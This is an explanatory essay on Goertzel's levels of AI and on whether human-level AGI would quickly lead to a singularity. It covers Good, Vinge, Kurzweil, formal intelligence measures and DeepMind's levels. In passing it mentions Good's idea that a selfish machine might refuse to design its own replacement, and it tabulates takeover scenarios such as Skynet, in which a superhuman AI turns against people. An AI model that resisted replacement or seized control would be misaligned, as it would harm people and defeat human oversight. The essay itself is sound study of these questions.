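# Goertzel's levels of AI and whether human-level AI would quickly lead to a singularity

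## What "AGI" and "singularity" mean, and where the question comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that solves complex problems across many domains and applies what it learns in one domain to others. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program that can only play chess. Ben Goertzel, the American computer scientist who did the most to popularize the term AGI, argues that an AGI of roughly human ability would soon lead to minds far more intelligent than ours once it could understand and redesign itself. Other researchers expect slow progress beyond the human level, and some expect little or no progress. The question is whether human-level AGI would lead to far greater intelligence within months, within decades, or not at all.

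"Human-level" refers to overall ability. A human-level AGI does not have to think the way people do. It could be far better than a person at arithmetic but somewhat worse at judging character.

### AGI, intelligence explosion, singularity

People often run three events together here, and a good deal of the disagreement gets easier to follow once they are apart.

The arrival of AGI is an engineering event in which somebody builds a machine with about the general ability of a person. The definition doesn't imply that anything else will follow.

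An intelligence explosion is a rise from human-level AGI to far greater intelligence, driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system does the next round of the work. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, describe it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. The more usual term for the end point, superintelligence, is less demanding. It means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain, so a machine could qualify by greatly outperforming every individual without surpassing humanity as a whole. Superintelligence also doesn't require an explosion, since human researchers might develop it slowly through their own work, over a century.

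A singularity is a period of technical change so fast that people can neither follow nor predict it. Whether one is happening depends on how fast the world is changing and how well people can keep up, so the intelligence of any particular machine isn't enough to establish one.

Muehlhauser and Salamon, like many other writers, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events. But it is easy to imagine each event in the chain happening without the next one following.

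Take AGI without an explosion. Suppose a company builds a machine as able as a good engineer, which costs as much to run as an engineer's salary and is no better than its makers at AI research. The field has then gained some colleagues. Progress picks up a little, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, even that may fade. There is an odder possibility too, which the statistician Irving John Good raised in the early 1960s: a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. (His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.)

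An intelligence explosion could also happen without a singularity. AI systems in a data centre might improve rapidly while factories, clinical trials and courts went on at their usual speed, so people outside could still see roughly what was coming. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for something similar. He expected superhuman intelligences fairly soon, but thought people could constrain them with rules or physical confinement and examine their results before using them.

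A singularity could even happen without AGI, if people became smarter instead. The essay that gave the singularity its name already included this possibility.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea that thinking machines would quickly surpass people is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". It also credits I. J. Good with describing how this would happen in 1959, some years before he named the process.

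In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the main problem as building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building one with the latent intelligence of a human baby would be mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point, which he guessed would come in 1978, Good expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any science had seen before.

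He wrote that machines might hit a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. People would then have to make do with machines that were "fantastically useful" for looking things up, and that translated languages and wrote music and poetry very quickly but without much inspiration. One of the book's editors added a separate doubt in brackets, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

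The version that everyone now quotes came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself is only a few sentences long, and it goes like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
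2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines too, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

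Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far better than the cleverest person at everything intellectual, including designing machines. A human-level AGI is only about as good as a person, so anyone who applies the argument to AGI has to add a step that gets from there to Good's machine. In 1962 Good thought this step would be cheap, requiring only a slightly more expensive baby. The argument's five steps give a direction but no timetable, and "explosion" is Good's word for how fast he expected things to move in that direction. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, most likely out of "vast artificial neural circuitry".

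Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" for this idea. He had used it in a 1983 magazine piece, but the text that spread was his essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued that creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, because they would make progress much faster, including progress in creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale.

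Vinge's analogy was with evolution. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can only test an invention by living with it. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would make the new era as different from ours as we are from the lower animals. Developments that people had thought were a million years away might then arrive in the next century. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

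Vinge pointed out that John von Neumann had used the word before him. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". But von Neumann seemed to mean more and more ordinary progress, while Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity. Without them, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches.

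Vinge thought those minds could also come from enhancing humans, and he listed four ways to get them: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans.

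He also distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. He used "weakly superhuman" for a mind like ours that ran, say, a million times faster. Strong superhumanity would be more than that, though he admitted it was hard to say what. To show the difference, he asked the reader to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and doubted that even "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce a single human insight.

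Vinge also described how the singularity might never happen. Hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever become conscious. Vinge wrote that people would probably look back on this period as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced the idea to general readers in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extrapolates trends in technology to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. By then people were using "singularity" in several senses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, complained in 2007 that these contradict one another. Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, whereas Good expected progress to accelerate suddenly at that point and Vinge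 held that nobody could predict what would happen after it.

People have since used "singularity" even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", although he also described one long exponential curve with no single tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. Under Vinge's definition, such claims would mean that greater-than-human intelligence already drives progress and that our models of the future have stopped working.

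### Goertzel and the term "AGI"

Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1990, at age 23. He has worked on AI since the late 1980s and held university posts in mathematics, computer science and psychology between 1989 and 1997.

Goertzel did not invent the term AGI, though people often credit him with it. According to Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on approaches to powerful AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, and he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. Kurzweil was using "strong AI" at the time, but that seemed insulting because it implied everyone else's AI was weak, and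 philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines really have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure.

Accounts differ on how the term "AGI" was chosen. Peter Voss, another AI developer, told Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on it together. Goertzel dates his book to 2005, but bibliographies usually give 2007. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also gives 2007 as the year he popularised the term. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already written of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel learned of the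 article only some years after his book had its title.

The name "AGI" caught on because researchers who still wanted to build general-purpose AI needed a word for it. The AI researcher Pei Wang has maintained an online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, since 2007. Wang (2007) recounts how mainstream researchers gave up on general-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s and turned to solutions for particular domains. He writes that many of those who kept the original goal see AGI as the old "AI", with a G added to distinguish it from the narrower work that had taken over the label. About 40 researchers attended a first workshop in 2006. A conference series began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009.

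There is still no agreed meaning for the "general" in AGI. The non-profit Globaia quotes several differing definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Pennachin and Goertzel require a program that solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. In a 2007 paper with Wang, Goertzel required only the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience.

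The definition of AGI affects how soon a singularity seems likely to follow. A system that meets OpenAI's definition outperforms people at most paid work, which includes AI research, so it seems close to being able to improve AI itself. But a system defined only by its potential to learn anything could be fully general and still learn slowly. In a published talk, Goertzel (2007) described an AGI as a system that can reflect on itself and learn and adapt creatively.

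Some researchers have tried to replace the definitions with a measurement. Fortune (2026) describes a framework from a team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. The framework divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains taken from a standard psychological model of human ability. The best system the team tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, scored 57%. Others say that AGI has already arrived. Wang regards all such announcements as personal opinions as long as the field has no agreed way to measure AGI.

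Goertzel has long worked on AI himself. Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2007) listed him under two companies, Novamente and Biomind. When the Lex Fridman Podcast released *Ben Goertzel* (2020), he was the designer of OpenCog, a software framework for building AGI, and the founder of SingularityNET, which uses blockchains to distribute AI. He was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Sophia. He had been a director of research at MIRI, and he helped to organise the annual AGI conference. He still runs SingularityNET. In 2023 he publicly opposed efforts to curb AI research, and said that AGI was only a few years away and would do humanity more good than harm.

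Goertzel forecasts what AGI will lead to and also works on building it for a living. He knows the engineering firsthand, unlike many of his critics. But he also leads projects that look much more attractive to backers if AGI is near and will change everything soon after it arrives.

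## Goertzel's levels of AI, from narrow programs to superhuman minds

Goertzel distinguishes five levels of AI: narrow AI, AGI, human-level AGI, self-understanding AGI, and AGI with roughly 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. He set them out over several texts, chiefly a journal article, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), and an essay with the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011). The levels are defined by different criteria. AGI is broader than narrow AI, human-level AGI has a certain overall ability, and self-understanding AGI has one particular skill, designing AI.

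### Narrow AI and AGI

Goertzel's examples of narrow AI are a chess program that can't play shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and a program that can diagnose kidney cancer but not gall-bladder cancer. A good human chess player could learn the basics of shogi in an afternoon, but for the chess program to play it, a programmer has to add the new pieces and rules and change how the program evaluates a position. Goertzel says that the generality lies in the programmer, who sees what the two games have in common.

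This gives a usable test, which is to change the task a little and see whether the program adapts itself or people have to adapt it. DeepMind's AlphaZero is harder to classify, since it learned both chess and shogi by playing against itself. But its developers supplied the rules of each game and trained a separate network for each, so what it learned about chess didn't help it play shogi.

An AGI would adapt to new situations by itself. The least demanding example in Loosemore and Goertzel's essay is a "general household factotum". In an unfamiliar house, this machine would have to use what it had learned elsewhere to operate the cooker, learn the family's habits and deal with a blocked drain.

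Goertzel thinks no real system could have unlimited generality, so he doesn't require it. Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any general intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures that fit the environment it came from. People are like this too. Goertzel (2023) points out in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that we handle other people's opinions of other people's opinions fairly well, but do worse with the same kind of nesting in abstract mathematics.

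Although generality comes in degrees, Goertzel also holds what he calls the "core AGI hypothesis", that building systems of broad scope is qualitatively different from building narrow ones. The opening chapter of his book with Pennachin, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, had already argued that researchers overestimate how much solving isolated subproblems contributes to real AI. Many deep-learning researchers instead expect steady improvement of today's neural networks to lead to human ability. On their view, the boundary between narrow AI and AGI is mostly a matter of where to draw a line, but if Goertzel is right, narrow systems could keep improving for a long time without becoming AGI.

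### Human-level, human-like, human-capable

Goertzel avoids the term "strong AI" because the philosopher John Searle used it for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Even if a machine passed every test of ability, whether it has a mind could remain an open question.

Goertzel isn't satisfied with "human-level" either. People may not be very clever compared with other possible minds, which would make human level an arbitrary benchmark. A machine whose strengths are very different from a person's is also hard to rank. If it proves theorems better than any mathematician but can't tell when a customer is being sarcastic, whether it is above or below human level depends on how much weight each skill gets. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds the more basic objection that there is no single human level, because people differ enormously in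 how well they do any given kind of mental work.

The term survives because the alternatives are clumsy, and overall ability does at least give a rough test.

Whether a machine is "human-like" is a separate matter that depends on how it works inside. A brain emulation, a working copy of a scanned brain run on a computer, would be human-like. If it copied an ordinary adult and ran at normal speed, it would also be human-level. At a hundredth of normal speed it would still be human-like, but few people would call it human-level. In his 2007 article, Goertzel accepts emulation as one plausible route to human-level AI and describes another, in which AIs that don't think like people reach human level by operating in virtual worlds.

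By 2023 Goertzel had replaced "human-level" with "human-capable", which describes an AGI at least as intelligent as people in each major respect in which people are intelligent. This standard is stricter because it excludes a machine that is brilliant at arithmetic but slightly worse than people at judging character, which can still count as human-level. Goertzel thought it very likely that any human-capable machine would be vastly superhuman in some respects, as computers already are at multiplying large numbers.

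### The household helper and the laboratory worker

A household helper could be an AGI without knowing how to improve one, just as many people can run a household well but couldn't do AI research. Even a million such helpers would hardly speed up AI research. Loosemore and Goertzel say there would be no explosion in this case, only "growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thought would still limit the work.

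Loosemore and Goertzel's argument assumes an AGI that can think analytically and imaginatively about how to improve the design of intelligent systems. They call it a "self-understanding, human-level AGI" because they find another name, "seed AGI", too dramatic. To qualify, it must be able to do the work of a researcher at an AGI laboratory. They date the start of an intelligence explosion to when a well-qualified AGI starts work at one.

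"Self-understanding" is a slightly misleading name for this, because an engineer can fully understand a design and still go years without finding a way to improve it. The essay's standard is higher than understanding, since the machine has to compete with the best that the human intellect can achieve.

Loosemore and Goertzel are inconsistent about how this level relates to AGI in general. They first argue that any AGI will be capable of self-understanding by definition, because an AGI has all the forms of intelligence that people have and some people will understand AGI design by then. In the next paragraph they allow that a system could meet the bare minimum for AGI without being able to work in a laboratory. They then reserve the term "the first real AGI" for the machine that can. A reader who misses this change could easily think they argue that any AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion.

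Goertzel's 2023 term, "human-capable AGI", narrows the gap between the levels. If such an AGI can do everything intellectual that people can, it can do AI research, since some people can. The household helper would not qualify. This definition makes it much easier to argue that human-capable AGI would lead to more advanced AI, but it also makes human-capable AGI harder to build.

Goertzel's five levels have no place for a machine that would be excellent at AI research but poor at nearly everything else. Such a machine might still be narrow AI by his test of breadth, yet it could do the research needed to reach the next level.

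### 100H and 1,000H

Loosemore and Goertzel describe the top level using a unit they call H, where 1H is human-level general intelligence. The intelligence explosion they have in mind would take an AGI to 100H or 1,000H, "very loosely speaking". They don't rule out going further, but think discussing it would stretch our present ideas too far.

They illustrate this with an AGI scientist who wakes up with a high-school knowledge of physics and has invented relativity by the next day. This assumes that the whole factor of 1,000 is in the speed of thought. Even then, one day is a little too short, since Einstein took about nine years to get from school to special relativity, and a thousandth of that is more than three days. They also suggest that a 1,000H machine might produce the next thousand years of science and technology in a single year, provided that physical experiments didn't slow it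 down.

H covers both how fast a machine thinks and what Loosemore and Goertzel call "depth of thought", meaning better mechanisms for thinking. Speed can be measured by timing a machine and a person on the same problem, but depth has no comparable measure. Loosemore and Goertzel only compare it to the differences between animals, saying the explosion could produce AGIs as far beyond people as people are beyond mice or cockroaches. They don't try to say how far that is.

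A machine that meets one of these two standards may not meet the other. A physicist who thinks a thousand times faster might well invent relativity in a few days, but a mouse, like Vinge's dog, presumably never would, however fast it thought. Goertzel later wrote that animal psychology offers no clear way to compare general intelligence across species, or even to tell whether cats or dogs are smarter, which also seems to weaken the animal comparison.

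Loosemore and Goertzel concede that no precise, objective measure of general intelligence extends well beyond the human range, but argue that "intelligence explosion" is a qualitative idea and that common sense is enough for it. That seems fair for the limited claim that a world with superhuman machines would be very unlike ours, but less so when they compare an AGI that doubles its intelligence in two months with one that takes five years. If the improvement were in depth of thought, nobody could tell whether a machine had gone from 200H to 400H.

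### A formula for general intelligence

By then Goertzel had a formal definition of intelligence, which starts from an informal one, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a very similar definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) treats the two as basically in agreement, with Goertzel's placing more emphasis on the real world.

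Legg and Hutter had also expressed their version mathematically. They consider every environment that a computer program could generate, and for each one take the total reward an agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit in the shortest program that generates an environment halves its weight. The weighted sum is the agent's "universal intelligence". This definition is precise and applies to far more than people. But nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, and an environment's weight doesn't depend on how often any real creature encounters it.

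Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, replaced those weights with ones that can fit the situations an agent actually faces. He called the result pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives it in a form that comes to this:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here π is the agent, μ an environment, g a goal and T a stretch of time. In words:

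1. Take a combination of environment, goal and stretch of time.
2. Multiply the importance of the environment (ν) by the importance of the goal in that environment (γ).
3. Multiply by 1 if that length of time makes sense for judging the goal, and by 0 if it doesn't (τ). A minute is long enough to judge a chess move but not a gardener.
4. Multiply by the reward that the agent can expect (V).
5. Do the same for every other combination, and add up the results.

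Suppose only three goals matter, each in one environment and over one reasonable period. A chess program plays perfectly but can do nothing else, while a general assistant is mediocre at everything.

| Goal | Weight | Chess program's expected reward | Assistant's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Housework | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.2** | **0.4** |

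By this measure, the assistant is twice as intelligent as the chess program. But if chess had a weight of 0.6 and the other two goals 0.2 each, the chess program would score higher, 0.6 to 0.4. Goertzel accepts this, since his definition is explicitly relative to a choice of environments and goals. So two people who care about different things can rank the same two machines in opposite orders without either being wrong.

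Goertzel's second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the reward for each goal by the computing resources used on it. If the assistant uses ten units of computation per goal and the chess program uses one, their scores with the original weights become 0.04 and 0.2, so the chess program is ahead again.

Neither score measures breadth, so Goertzel added a separate quantity called intellectual breadth. It is the entropy of an agent's successes, which measures how evenly they are spread over different situations. The chess program succeeds at only one goal, so its breadth is 0. The assistant's breadth is about 1.49 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three goals. An assistant that was ten times worse at everything would have the same breadth, which is why Goertzel describes breadth as largely independent of skill.

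The 2010 paper presents its measure of generality as a rigorous way to tell general AI from narrow AI. The measure is rigorous once somebody has listed the situations and chosen a cut-off, but the result depends heavily on the list. If chess openings, middlegames and endgames are listed as separate situations, the chess program's breadth is no longer 0.

The formula can't easily supply the missing definition of H. No system in the example can score more than 1, so nothing could be a thousand times as intelligent as an assistant that scores 0.4. The efficient version has no such ceiling, but if the resource it counts is computing steps, moving a program to hardware a thousand times faster helps only where a goal has a deadline, because the program still takes the same number of steps to reach each goal. Yet the main example of a 1,000H machine in the essay with Loosemore is a human-level mind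 on much faster hardware.

Goertzel has since moved away from a single score. In 2021 he repeated the formulas, but wrote that intelligence in general is open-ended and that no number or list of numbers captures it. He treated skill at achieving goals as one of several things to measure. The others include "joy", "growth" and "choice", which he defines abstractly (joy is the persistence of patterns over time, and growth the creation of new ones). He also argued that engineers shouldn't build real general intelligences to maximize a single quantity. This may well be a better picture of minds, but it further weakens the case for 1,000H as a meaningful quantity.

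### What language models lack, according to Goertzel

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They are hard to classify as narrow or general AI, because one model can write a sonnet, fix a spreadsheet and explain a contract. Goertzel examined the models of mid-2023, such as GPT-4, and classed them as narrow. He thinks they don't look narrow because their range is so wide compared with any one person's. He therefore proposed replacing "narrow" with "closed-scope", meaning that a model can handle some of the tasks people have demonstrated on the internet but doesn't generalize to qualitatively different situations. He argues that people have a more open-ended intelligence, which is why the internet is full of things that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago.

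Goertzel lists many weaknesses in the models. They invent facts and are bad at telling the real from the made-up. Their symbols have little connection to anything outside language. They have a limited ability to model the world, very little ability to model other minds, and trouble with long chains of reasoning. Their writing tends to be banal, and they don't set their own direction. He traces many of these weaknesses to the models' basic design, which he compares with a standard account of the human mind in which the mind has separate kinds of memory and learns continually as it acts. He therefore concludes that improving such models bit by bit is not a practical way to reach human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He thinks they could still be important parts of a larger system, and one candidate he discusses is his own project, OpenCog Hyperon.

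The case for "closed-scope" has two weaknesses. Goertzel reports that GPT-4 reasoned well about ethical dilemmas among aliens with unfamiliar customs, and he took this to go beyond matching situations in its training data. His argument about the last hundred years also compares a single model with the whole of humanity. Most people never invent a new kind of task, yet Goertzel doesn't doubt that they have general intelligence. The argument should rest instead on his claim that individuals adapt far better than the models do.

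Goertzel's record of predicting the limits of neural networks is mixed. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how to achieve abstract reasoning or complex language processing with systems whose abilities emerge purely from low-level learning. In 2023 he acknowledged that part of this was no longer true, because language models handle complex language quite well. He also warned that any ability he described would probably have improved by the time people read about it, and said he cared more about the overall pattern of successes and failures. Each item on his list therefore needs rechecking before anyone applies it to a 2026 model.

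### Another set of levels, from Google DeepMind

The best-known alternative comes from a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate a system on performance and generality separately. A system is either narrow, with a clearly scoped set of tasks, or general, with a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Above a level 0 for things that aren't AI, there are five levels of performance:

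- *Emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- *Competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- *Expert*: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- *Exceptional*: at or above the 99th percentile.
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone.

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most of the tasks. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow, and it would also count as narrow AI under Goertzel's test.

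The two schemes classify ChatGPT differently. Morris and colleagues classed the September 2023 version as "Emerging AGI". They rated it Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Goertzel, writing in the same month, considered it closed-scope AI and therefore not AGI of any kind.

Both Goertzel and Morris's team saw ChatGPT as a broad system that fell well short of people, but they disagreed about what makes a system general. Morris and colleagues judge generality by the range of tasks a system can do and deliberately ignore how it does them. Goertzel asks whether the system could cope with something unlike anything in its training data, and treats its internal design as evidence of whether it could. He also counts the lack of self-direction among the things that separate language models from human minds.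 Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, so people can build an AGI and still choose to use it only as a tool.

The choice of scheme affects predictions about ChatGPT's successors. If ChatGPT was already an Emerging AGI, they could become Competent and then Expert just by getting better at more tasks. In Goertzel's view, they would first need a different design.

The levels match up only roughly:

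| Goertzel's level | Test | Nearest level in Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Needs people to adapt it when the task changes | Narrow AI, at any level of performance |
| AGI | Transfers what it learns across many domains | Emerging AGI or higher, if it can learn new skills |
| Human-level AGI | Has about the overall ability of a person | Competent AGI |
| Self-understanding AGI | Could do research at an AGI laboratory | Competent AGI or higher, if AI research is among its strengths |
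| AGI at 100H to 1,000H | Makes discoveries 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people | Artificial superintelligence |

The row for self-understanding AGI is the hardest to fill in. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but AI research need not be one of them. If it is, the machine is as good as the median AI researcher and could probably work in a laboratory. Two machines rated Competent could therefore differ in whether they count as self-understanding, the distinction that matters most to Loosemore and Goertzel.

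Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they don't say which tasks a general system has to master or what proportion of them, and they offer no benchmark, because they think settling these questions will take many more people. Their scale also stops where Goertzel's top level begins. A percentile can't go above 100, so a machine slightly better than the best person at most tasks gets the same rating as one that does a thousand years of science in a year. Keep the Future Human divides this range in two. It uses "full" AGI for a system that matches or beats top experts at essentially every mental task, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms human experts collectively. Its suggested minimum for superintelligence is a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, all running at 100 times human speed.

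## Goertzel's scenarios and dates for what follows human-level AGI

Goertzel's levels do not specify how long machines would take to get from one to the next, or what would happen to people in the meantime. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, his 2007 response to Kurzweil's book, he described several possible futures but did not predict any of them. He was bolder in his talks, where he gave dates, some of which have now passed.

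### Scenarios instead of a forecast

Goertzel thought the long-term future of AGI was too hard to predict directly, so he turned to scenario analysis, a method for planning under great uncertainty. Planners write several specific stories about how a complex system might develop, then work through each one. Proulx (2007), summarizing the article, reports that Goertzel wanted AI researchers, technology pundits, and social and business leaders to pool their knowledge and intuition in writing these stories.

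Kurzweil estimated how likely a singularity was and when it would come. Goertzel objected that people tend to be overconfident, so such estimates should come with confidence intervals. He preferred Vinge's emphasis on how little anyone can know about what is coming.

He sorted the possible futures into three families:

- *Steady incremental progress.* AI keeps improving bit by bit, and there is no sudden break even if it eventually reaches human level.
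- *Dead end.* Research on general intelligence stalls. Narrow AI may go on being useful, but nobody gets from there to AGI.
- *AGI-based singularity.* Somebody builds an AGI that can improve itself, and it soon becomes far more intelligent than people.

Two people could agree that human-level AGI will arrive in 2035 and still disagree about whether steady progress or a singularity will follow.

The singularity family has six variants, which differ mainly in who or what ends up in control:

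| Scenario | What happens | Who or what controls the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet, after the computer network in the *Terminator* films | A superhuman AI turns against people | The AI |
| Kurzweil | People merge with their machines and become superhuman themselves | Enhanced people |
| Sysop, short for "system operator" | One superintelligence enforces basic rules on everybody, much as an administrator does on a shared computer | The AI, following the rules its designers gave it |
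| AI Big Brother | An AGI watches people and stops them from misusing dangerous technology | The AI, as a guard |
| Singularity Steward | An AGI helps people through the transition to superintelligence | The AI, as a guide |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | An AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and acts on that | Humanity's improved wishes, as the AI understands them |

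The AI has most of the power in all of these scenarios except Kurzweil's. The Skynet and Sysop scenarios differ in whether the designers managed to build a machine that looks after people. Kurzweil avoids this problem by expecting people and machines to merge. He still talks this way, and Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him describing AI as "a way of us expanding who we are".

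The article's purpose was to show that Kurzweil's future was plausible but not the only plausible one, and it didn't need probabilities for that. But without probabilities, a list of scenarios can't be wrong in the way a forecast can, because whatever happens will probably resemble something on the list.

### Kurzweil's route, and the 16 years

Kurzweil's route to a singularity has four steps:

1. Scan human brains.
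2. Use the scans to make brain emulations.
3. Study the emulations to learn how human intelligence works.
4. Use that knowledge to build AGI systems that can improve themselves.

He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The first date comes largely from trends in hardware. By Goertzel's account, Kurzweil calculated that a desktop computer or a server would have roughly the capability of a human brain by 2029, and figured that software would then catch up. By 2045 a laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species. Kurzweil was sure enough of his trends to tell AI researchers in July 2006 why they could be confident of a machine that passes the Turing test within a quarter of a century, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. (A machine passes this test if people can't tell from its conversation that it isn't human.)

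Sixteen years seems a long time between human-level AI and a singularity if the AI can redesign itself. Goertzel attributed the gap to Kurzweil's route, brain emulation, because a digitised human brain is probably badly suited to rapid self-improvement. The brain didn't evolve to be easy for engineers to modify, and an emulated person wouldn't automatically understand how their own brain worked. Researchers would still have to find that out by studying the emulations. They could skip this work if they had designed an AGI themselves from parts they understood. Goertzel could therefore accept Kurzweil's reasoning about emulations and still expect a much shorter gap for other kinds of AGI.

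Goertzel was also less optimistic than Kurzweil about when emulation would arrive. In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) guessed that it would take until around 2040, because neuroscientists didn't understand higher-level thinking at all. He thought emulation was more likely to work than a design from computer science, since an accurate copy of a working brain should be intelligent. But he thought the computer science approach could be much faster, because it wouldn't have to wait for anyone to map the brain.

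### Talking parrots in Second Life

Goertzel's route was to let AI systems grow up in virtual worlds. The 2007 article describes talking parrots in Second Life, an online world that its residents build. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits, and a built-in motivation to use language correctly. It would learn to talk from thousands of people, far more teachers than any child has. Baby-like avatars could explore the same world and use language to achieve their goals. These systems would lack the inborn biases that help a human child learn, but Goertzel hoped the number of teachers would make up for this.

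Goertzel thought this route could produce powerful AGI before anyone emulated a whole brain. As the systems became more intelligent, they would also become part of people's social networks, so he linked this route to the AI Big Brother and Singularity Steward scenarios, in which AGI is closely involved with human society.

The project was at a much earlier stage. Goertzel's company Novamente had put an AI into a simulated world made with a free video game engine. The AI controlled one humanoid figure and a human teacher controlled another. They played fetch, or the teacher hid an object to see whether the AI remembered that the object still existed, which babies also have to learn. Goertzel admitted that the software had bugs and that the figure walked awkwardly. He estimated that his team had written perhaps 40 per cent of the system, and three people worked on it full-time.

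Today's most capable AI systems, large language models, learned from text on the internet rather than from scanned brains or a virtual childhood. Goertzel said in 2026 that nobody had foreseen the pattern in which AI would acquire its abilities. He still counts the result as support for Kurzweil's broader claim that AI software approaches human ability as computers approach the power of the brain. That claim is hard to test because almost any method that succeeded once computers were fast enough would be consistent with it.

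### Goertzel's dates and what happened

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a later one, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the 2009 summit that he joked he had only seven years left. All three point to 2016. Goertzel kept to that date until it was clearly going to fail, whereas many AI forecasters can be accused of always putting theirs the same distance away.

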